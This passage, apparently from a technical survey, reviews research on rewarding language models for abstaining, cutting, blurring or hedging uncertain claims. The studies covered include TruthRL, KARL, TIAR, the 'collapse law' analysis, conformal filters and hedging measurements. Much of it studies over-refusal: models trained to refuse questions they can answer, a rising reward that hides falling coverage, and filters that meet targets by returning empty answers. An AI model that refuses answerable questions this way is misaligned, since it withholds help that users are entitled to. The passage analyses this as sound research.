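Cheng and colleagues varied the cut-off and found that higher values gave fewer right answers and more correct refusals. They also trained one model on all the cut-offs, with an instruction in each question stating how cautious to be, so that a user could adjust its caution without retraining. To compare methods that use different cut-offs, an evaluator has to recalculate over-abstention under a single rule.

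## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward abstention

Refusal-aware tuning needs a list, made before training starts, of questions the model should decline, and the list goes out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this list. The model writes its own replies to each training question, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A developer can give "I don't know" its own score and see which questions the model learns to decline.

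### The three-valued reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave each reply +1 if it was right, 0 if it abstained and −1 if it was wrong. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses right-or-wrong rewards, which treat abstaining the same as a wrong answer.

They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as did most of the researchers below. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, often eight. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely.

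Suppose six of eight replies are wrong and two abstain. With right-or-wrong rewards, all eight score 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With the three-valued reward, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention 0, so the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each abstention then has a normalized advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

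*TruthRL* tested Llama and Qwen models on four question-answering benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. Abstention rose during training on one group of questions and fell on another, so the model had not simply become more cautious about everything. In the main comparison, the *TruthRL* reward cut the hallucination rate from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised a truthfulness score from 5.3% to 37.2%. If that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0% and right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%, an increase that extra caution alone could not have produced. Wei and colleagues report 28.9% fewer hallucinations and 21.1% higher truthfulness than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

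### Changing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. Each table cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

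| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, and that they work better for larger models. Granite did lose accuracy severely, giving two-thirds fewer right answers at a reward of 0 and refusing every question at 0.3. Qwen3 did better, but at a reward of 0 it made as many errors as the untrained model and gave about ten fewer right answers per 100 questions. At 0.3 it gave 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones. The evidence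 on size comes from one model of each size, from different developers, and Qwen3 also had more medical knowledge to begin with. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a share near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and neighbouring rows may differ by chance.

On Hendrycks MATH, a set of hard problems without answer options, the reward had no effect on abstention at first. Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After reinforcement learning, it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried first fine-tuning Granite on medical questions, with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know", and then applying reinforcement learning. This model got 35% of the math problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. It made half as many errors as the untrained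 model but got about 11 fewer problems right per 100. Compared with the model that had only reinforcement learning, it had 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems.

### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how training with the three-valued reward can lead a model to refuse questions. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions and sorted the groups of replies by whether they contained right answers, wrong answers or abstentions. Most of the groups from which a model could learn about abstaining had wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers.

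In such a group, GRPO gives abstentions a positive advantage whenever they score even slightly higher than errors. In the example above, lowering the abstention reward from 0 to −0.9 leaves the advantage at +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned to answer. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. It was worst with batches of 64, where the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

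The remedy combines a reward that depends on the group of replies with a two-stage training schedule. If at least one reply in the group is right, right answers earn +1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, under which a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward, to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

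Gao and colleagues also trained both models with TruthRL's reward. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions that neither method saw in training.

| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama, BioASQ | None | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
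| | Three-valued reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| | KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | Three-valued reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL gave more right answers than the untrained model in all three comparisons and made far fewer errors. On BioASQ it was clearly better than the three-valued reward for most purposes, with 19 more right answers per 100 questions and 5.5 more wrong ones. On Natural Questions the choice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. For Qwen, KARL gave 14 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones, so the three-valued reward scores higher even when a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right answer earns. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first there, using a reliability score that combines the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions without a stated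 penalty for errors.

The reward favours answering because it counts a question as solvable if at least one reply in the group is right. In a group of eight where the other seven replies all attempt an answer, an abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong. Answering then earns more on average once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's reward. The 20% threshold rises as more of the other replies abstain.

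Comparing KARL only with the untrained model understates how many correct answers it gives up. Llama trained with right-or-wrong rewards answered 56.3% of Natural Questions correctly and 43.7% incorrectly. Compared with that model, KARL gave 13.6 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

When Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage of KARL's schedule, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back because there were no abstentions left to reward. When they left out the right-or-wrong rewards, the share of right answers fell to 36.0%. KARL also lowered scores on reasoning tests less than the three-valued reward did. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.5% with KARL and to 53.4% with the three-valued reward.

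### Rewards that depend on how often attempts succeed

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also makes the value of abstaining depend on the question. It adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstention in the group, where p is the share of attempted answers that are right. Abstentions gain 0.5 if one attempt in four is right and lose 0.5 if three in four are.

Pan and colleagues derive the term by subtracting the gain lost by abstaining, p, from the loss avoided, 1 − p. They describe the three-valued reward as the special case p = 0.5, which treats all questions as equally hard. But under both schemes, abstaining yields more reward on average when fewer than half of the attempts succeed. TIAR only strengthens the incentives to abstain below that point and to answer above it.

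The term is added after normalization because raising the reward for abstaining on a hard question also raises the group's average, which shrinks the advantage of the few right answers. When the term was put into the reward itself, accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%.

The gains from TIAR were small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B once each, for 20 steps on 656 questions, with settings taken from TruthRL, and tested them on AbstentionBench. Their main score, abstention F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. TIAR beat the three-valued reward on abstention F1 in 17 of 31 datasets and on accuracy in 11 of 24, which is close to what chance would produce. Pan and colleagues claim the best abstention F1 in five of six categories, but on the six datasets they chose to represent those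 categories, TIAR has the best or joint best score on two for Llama and three for Qwen. Using 0.3 times the correction gave worse results than either the full correction or none, which could be a real instability or noise from single runs.

### The collapse law

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how a penalty for errors can lead a model to refuse questions it can answer. They study a reward like TruthRL's, but with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Che and colleagues call this penalty the KL anchor, and many practitioners expect it to prevent runaway changes.

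In the model they analyse, each question gets a number v, and the chance of answering is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v). If q is the chance of being right, answering earns an average of m = (1 + λ)q − λ. Training then pushes v by

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting value and β the strength of the anchor. The factor in front multiplies both the reward's push and the anchor's pull, and it shrinks to zero as the model stops answering. The table shows both forces for a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, with λ = 4.5, β = 0.001 and a starting model that answers 88% of questions.

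| Chance of answering | Shared factor | Reward's push towards answering | Anchor's pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0072 | 0.00007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.000001 |

Training can teach a model to refuse questions it would usually get right, even though the reward favours answering them, because the model uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer every question. Suppose it has a 25% chance of answering correctly on 80% of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering earns −3.1 on the hard questions and +0.7 on the easy ones, an average of −2.4, so the shared parameters move towards refusing everything. By the time the hard questions stop affecting the parameters, there is almost nothing left to move the model back towards answering the easy ones.

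Collapse in their model requires three conditions, and removing any one prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the answer threshold λ/(1 + λ).
- All questions share a bounded readout. The same few parameters decide whether to answer, and the signal from any one question can shift the decision only by a limited amount. With a separate gate for each question, training settles close to Chow's rule.
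- Abstention is an action that the model takes during training, so the model can learn to take it every time.

The KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point is too weak to prevent total refusal. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, refusing all of them moves it a KL distance of only about 2.1. At β = 0.05, the top of the usual range, that adds a penalty of about 0.11 points per question, while answering loses about 2 points in the example. Reversing the standard direction of the KL penalty would prevent total refusal, because the penalty would become infinite as the chance of answering reached zero.

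A rising training reward can hide falling coverage. Suppose the model already answers only a small share p of questions, loses d points on each attempt and scores zero when it abstains. The mean reward is −pd. Training lowers the shared gate at the rate pd, so p falls at the rate p²d. This gives p ≈ 1/(dt), where t is training time, and a mean reward of about −1/t. The reward rises towards zero as coverage falls towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. Che and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match this law up to logarithmic factors. In one simulation the mean reward was about −0.007 at t = 100 and −0.0005 at t = 1,000.

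The collapse isn't permanent. The few remaining attempts slowly shift towards questions the model can answer, and answering eventually earns a positive reward on average again. In the simulation, the mean reward crossed zero at about t = 11,500. But refusing remained the model's most likely choice on every question until some point between t = 30,000 and t = 50,000, and with other settings the model still refused everything at t = 10 million.

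### How group normalization changes the penalty

GRPO can also make the size of the penalty irrelevant. Suppose one reply in a group of eight is wrong and the rest abstain. The wrong reply has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 9 or 1. A single right reply among abstentions has an advantage of +2.65. When a model rarely answers a question, most groups that contain an answer have only one, so the update depends only on whether the answer is right more often than wrong. The effective penalty is then 1 and the answer threshold 1/2, regardless of the penalty the developer set.

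For λ = 4.5, a model is meant to abstain when it is less than 82% likely to be right, but GRPO would train it to start answering questions on which it is between 50% and 82% likely to be right. This happens only while the model answers these questions less than about one time in G, where G is the group size. Above that rate, GRPO trains the model to answer them less often, so its answer rate settles at roughly one in G.

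Some training systems discard groups of replies that all have the same reward and generate new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the reward's expected effect per generated reply, so it doesn't prevent the collapse.

### Tests on language models

The first experiment trained only a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen Qwen2.5 1.5B model, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. As the theory predicted, the size of the penalty had no effect at low answer rates. When the group size rose from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the penalty began to matter fell by a factor of 3.8, compared with a predicted factor of about 4.

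They then fine-tuned the whole 1.5B model on trivia questions. About 80% were questions it got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were questions it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each reply with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse". This experiment didn't use group normalization, so normalization could not have caused the collapse.

On 500 separate high-accuracy questions, the model's median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it had not forgotten the answers. In a control run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the low-accuracy questions caused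 the refusals on the high-accuracy ones. At the end of training, the gradients from the reward and from the anchor's gate term were both practically zero in the collapsed model, while the reward gradient in the control run was 108.

A single run with the 7B version of the model went differently. Before training, the model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to refuse, compared with 91% when it was not. Within ten training steps, its probability of answering fell to about 0.0001, where it stayed for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median probability returned to 1.0, though the average was only 0.65.

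### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and the score is

α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the model gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true chance of being right. After training, the developer sets the answer threshold and shows only answers with a confidence above it. A refusal therefore never stops the model from learning, and the same model can serve users who want different thresholds.

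The correctness reward is necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns an average of 0.79, but one that always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence earns 1. Che and colleagues show that α must exceed 1 to remove this incentive to answer wrongly, and they used 2.

In the 1.5B model, this training raised coverage of high-accuracy questions from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The rise in accuracy may partly reflect memorized answers, since a model can't work out trivia by reasoning. Che and colleagues read the model's confidence from its internal state with a small trained component. They did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words, which is how most users would see it.

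According to Che and colleagues, Damani and co-authors had already combined a correctness reward with a Brier score in a 2025 paper. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also replaced right-or-wrong rewards with strictly proper scoring rules in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why some three-valued rewards succeed

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and the successes of TruthRL and TIAR. Both methods already use a penalty of 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Collapse at that penalty also requires average accuracy below 50%, and they suggest that selected questions or retrieved documents probably keep accuracy above that level. They warn that where accuracy is below 50%, a rising reward may itself be a sign of collapse.

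The other experiments allow a rough check of the accuracy condition. Accuracy here is the share of attempted questions that the untrained model got right.

| Model, test and reward for abstaining | Accuracy before training | Answer threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA, −0.25 | 47% | 37.5% | 7% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA, 0 | 47% | 50% | 78% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA, 0.3 | 47% | 65% | 100% |
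| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA, 0 | 67.5% | 50% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA, 0.3 | 67.5% | 65% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions, 0 | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions, 0 | 34% | 50% | 83% |

Abstention was above 50% in every run where accuracy started below the threshold, and below 50% in every other run. TruthRL's headline figures also fit this pattern if its truthfulness score is right answers minus wrong ones, because that would put its starting accuracy on attempted questions at about 53%.

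However, sensible caution would produce much the same pattern. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones and gets fewer than half right, refusing everything is its best policy under TruthRL's reward. Granite's total refusal may therefore have been the best response to its reward. Only Che and colleagues checked that the model could still answer the questions it refused. They chose training questions that met the first condition, used a penalty of 4.5 and allowed refusal only through a fixed first token, so they did not test refusals in ordinary prose.

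Run length adds to the uncertainty. A 7B run stopped at step 6,000 would have appeared to collapse permanently, while one stopped at step 8,000 appeared to recover. Jha and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps and Pan and colleagues for 20, so their results may reflect a stage of training rather than its final outcome. Step counts are only roughly comparable because learning rates and batch sizes differ.

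The models trained with abstention rewards in these experiments had at most eight billion parameters. Che and colleagues argue that larger models also risk learning to refuse, citing AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training the others with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers would at first push them towards refusing. They acknowledge that this assumes each model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cut-off. The benchmark's questions may also be harder than those a developer would train on.

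## Experiments that cut, hedge or blur uncertain claims in answers

A model that refuses a question gives none of the information it could have provided. With longer answers, a developer can instead cut the doubtful claims, blur them by making them less specific, or hedge them.

### Cutting claims with a statistical guarantee

A filter that deletes low-scoring claims needs a cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose one that comes with a guarantee. The developer picks a target, such as 90%, and at least that share of filtered answers will then contain no unsupported claim. The method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses errors on past cases to decide how cautious to be on new ones:

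1. Have the model answer a set of calibration questions and split each answer into claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score and check which claims the evidence supports.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim.
4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × target, rounded up.
5. In new answers, delete every claim that doesn't score above the cut-off.

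Suppose the highest-scoring unsupported claims for nine calibration questions score 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 0.62, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. If a new question resembles the calibration questions, its highest-scoring unsupported claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of them it scores no higher than 0.62, so the filter deletes it.

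Raising the target to 90% moves the cut-off to 0.90, because one answer contained a false claim with that score. At 95%, the cut-off would be the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the method deletes everything. With few calibration questions, one false claim with a high score can determine how much is cut from every later answer.

Mohri and Hashimoto reported that their filter kept most of the original output at targets of 80% to 90%. But the guarantee is an average over questions, so a filter could meet a 90% target by succeeding on 99% of questions about famous people and 81% of an equal number about obscure ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that makes the guarantee hold within subgroups of prompts.

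### How much a strict target removes

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured the downsides of stricter targets for systems that search before answering. GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B could each make up to three searches per question. Each claim's score depended on how similar a retrieved passage was to the search query and to the claim. Rehman and Yeh repeatedly split 60 questions from each of three datasets into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table gives their results for a target of 95%.

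| Model | Dataset | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

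The filter met its target partly because an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported. Without filtering, about 65 of every 100 GPT-6 Luna answers to Natural Questions were fully supported and 35 contained an unsupported claim. With the 95% target, about 15 were fully supported, 2 contained an unsupported claim and 83 were empty, so by the usual definition the filter succeeded on 98 of the 100 questions. It removed 33 flawed answers but also 50 sound ones, which is worthwhile only if a flawed answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

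The small calibration set made the filter stricter than necessary. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the cut-off is the highest of the 30 recorded scores, which amounts to a target of 30/31, or about 97%. The similarity score may be a weak signal, since a passage that contradicts a claim can resemble it as closely as one that supports it. Each model also checked the support for its own claims, so the table is a poor basis for comparing them.

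Other conformal methods treat empty answers the same way. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters answers about images, limits the expected share of unsupported claims instead of requiring that there be none, and assigns zero risk to an empty answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses "coverage" to mean the share of filtered answers with no false claims. A filter that deletes everything has perfect coverage in this sense, but zero coverage in the selective classification sense. Both that paper and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separately report the share of claims kept.

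Even the share of claims kept can be misleading. If someone asks who wrote a novel, a filter that keeps the year and publisher but deletes the author's name has kept two of three claims without answering the question. None of the measures Rehman and Yeh reported would detect this.

Rejoining the remaining claims into prose can introduce new errors. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave models lists that averaged about 13 to 51 claims, depending on the task, and asked for a text that contained every claim and nothing else. No model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this perfectly in more than 30% of its outputs, though some of the failures only left out a claim. These models are now old, and extra training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's F1 against the list from 69.1% to 91.0%. But a conformal guarantee covers only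 the list of claims, so a system that rewrites the list as a paragraph would have to check the paragraph again.

### Training a model to cut its own claims

Filtering an answer after it is written also takes extra computation and can make the text less fluent. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to leave out doubtful claims as it writes. The user requests a factuality level, such as 90%, and the model should write as much as it can while keeping at least that share of its claims correct.

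To make the training examples, they had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write biographies, which GPT-4 split into facts. Mistral then judged whether each fact was true or false, and the probability it gave to "True" became the fact's confidence score. They deleted facts from the lowest score upwards until a target share of the remaining facts matched Wikipedia, and GPT-4 turned what was left back into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 examples about 450 people. Reaching 100% requires deleting every fact up to and including the most confident false one, which also determines a conformal cut-off.

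Gong and colleagues tested the model on 183 other people. The table shows the share of biographies that reached each level.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Prompt that states the level | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained model, prompt that states the level | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

At the 100% setting, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies contained only verified facts, while the untrained model produced none. At the 80% setting, training added only about five successful biographies out of 183. The trained model missed the requested level more than three-quarters of the time at every setting. It met the target more often at 100% than at 90%, and because any fully correct biography also meets the 90% level, a user who wanted 90% would have got it about twice as often by asking for 100%.

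Gong and colleagues also plotted the number of facts in the biographies against their factuality. The trained model wrote more facts than the other methods at the same factuality, most clearly when factuality was high. But the curves were close together, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the methods relying on a similar filtering principle. At the 100% setting the trained model still wrote some facts, though the paper doesn't give the number.

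The plots count every fact as informative, right or wrong. This matters little when comparing two methods at the same factuality, because the one with more facts also has more true ones. But when factuality differs, a model can look more informative by adding false facts. The experiment covered only English biographies and one model from 2023, so it doesn't show whether stronger models need this training.

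### Paying for precision and detail

A filter can only remove what a model has already written. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to get more true claims into the answer in the first place, with the reward behind the results on padding described earlier. Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and a faster version of VeriScore counted the answer's claims (T) and supported claims (F). The reward was

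F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term roughly measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An output in the wrong format scored −1.

The 1 added to T prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.50, while ten true claims out of ten score 0.91 and fifty out of fifty score 0.98. This may help explain why the number of supported claims rose even when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded only precision.

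Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is likely enough to be supported. For an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, the threshold is 73% without the detail term, 72% with the term at λ = 0.01 and 65% at λ = 0.1. All three are far higher than the 25% that F1@K implied for the long answer in the earlier example.

The table shows how the results changed as λ varied, with μ fixed at 0.1. As before, the win rate is against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o.

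| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| λ = 0 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The published headline figures, a 23.1-point rise in precision and 23% more supported claims, come from the model with λ = 0, whose reward had no separate term for detail. Raising λ to 0.1 added 15 supported and 6 unsupported claims per answer. Precision barely changed, but with this setting GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more than half the time, so the additional claims were probably less relevant.

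Before this stage, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten drafts for each question. This raised precision by 10.9 points but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, a typical loss of content. Reinforcement learning then raised both precision and the number of supported claims. By these measures, the training improved the tradeoff rather than only making the model more cautious.

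VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final score, although with different underlying models. A model trained this way may learn to make more claims that a web search easily confirms, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that it may adapt to the quirks of the checking system. Other researchers have since re-run the reward.

### Blurring a claim until the model is confident

People also adjust how precise they are when they are unsure. Someone who can't remember the day of an event may give only the year. In 1995 Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described this choice of "graininess" as a tradeoff between accuracy and informativeness.

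Suppose a model doesn't know exactly when a museum opened, and a developer samples 20 answers from it. Seven give 12 March 1931, five give 21 March 1931, four give 3 May 1931, three give dates in 1934 and one gives a date in 1928. The developer can treat the share of samples that fit an answer as the model's confidence in it. The last column of the table gives the information in each answer in bits, assuming the reader already knows the museum opened in the twentieth century. Each bit halves the number of possible dates.

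| Answer | Samples that fit | Possible days | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1931 | 35% | 1 | 15.2 bits |
| March 1931 | 60% | 31 | 10.2 bits |
| 1931 | 80% | 365 | 6.6 bits |
| The 1930s | 95% | 3,652 | 3.3 bits |

The model should answer "March 1931" at an answer threshold of 50%, "1931" at 75% and "the 1930s" at 90%. At the 75% threshold, a filter would delete the date, while blurring it to "1931" keeps 6.6 of its 15.2 bits of information.

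Ordinary tests give no credit for a correct but less specific answer, because they compare each answer with a single reference answer. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced GRANOLA QA, in which each question has several correct answers, from specific to general. For Barack Obama's date of birth, both "4 August 1961" and "1961" are correct. The test scores accuracy and informativeness separately, so a vague answer can be right without counting as fully informative.

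They also proposed DRAG, which samples several answers and combines them into one general enough to fit the model's uncertainty. Standard answers tended to be specific and were often wrong. When the test accepted general answers, DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for questions about rare people and places. Part of the gain comes from the more lenient marking, since general answers are more likely to be right. The results also show that a model can often give a correct general answer when its specific answer is wrong.

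Samples can agree more often than they are right. If a model repeats a popular misconception in all 20 samples, blurring leaves the misconception unchanged. Conformal calibration can correct for general overconfidence. The developer takes questions with known answers, finds how much each of the model's answers has to be broadened to include the correct one, and sets the threshold so that the desired share of answers include it. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme treat an imprecise claim as a set of possible answers and use a conformal guarantee to control how imprecise it should be. They also trained models to rewrite claims in this way, with an adjustable balance between factuality and specificity. The work by Goren and colleagues described earlier extends the approach to long answers.

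Blurring works well for dates, places and quantities, which can be given in more or less detail, but other claims have no useful general version. Whether two medicines are safe to take together is a yes-or-no question, so "it may depend" is a hedge. Even a true general answer can be useless, as when a tenant who needs the last day to appeal gets only the month. Readers of a vague answer also can't tell whether the model lacked the detail or left it out, so they may not know that it could have given a guess.

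### When a hedge tells the reader something

Hedging keeps the whole claim and adds a warning. The warning's usefulness depends on how much more often the model hedges wrong answers than right ones. The table compares three ways of hedging for a hypothetical model that gets 60 of 100 answers right.

| Hedging | Unhedged answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | – |
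| Every answer | – | 60 of 100 |
| 75% of wrong answers, 25% of right ones | 45 of 55 (82%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |

If a model hedges every answer or none, readers can't tell which ones to check. If it hedges selectively, they can rely on most of the unhedged answers and check the hedged ones. The calculation is the same as for a filter. Before hedging, there are 1.5 right answers for each wrong one. Among the unhedged answers there are 4.5, because the model leaves right answers unhedged at three times the rate of wrong ones. Unlike a filter, hedging doesn't remove the 15 right answers that the model marked as doubtful.

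Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested how well hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. They collected human ratings of how confident different hedged sentences sound and trained a small model to turn a sentence into a confidence score. They calculated the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that hedges don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Refusals counted as zero confidence, so some of the separation may come from refusals rather than hedges. The results below are for SimpleQA.

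| Model | Asked the question only | Also told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

By default, three of these five models worded their answers in ways that gave readers almost no help. Instructing the models to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but GPT-5 hardly at all. Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's hedges became more informative when it reasoned for longer before answering.

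Few users would think to add such an instruction, so Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge by default. They sampled ten answers per question, measured how much the answers disagreed in meaning, and trained the model on sentences whose hedging matched that disagreement. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google users, the measure rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, even though the training questions came from that dataset.

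### Calibrated and faithful hedges

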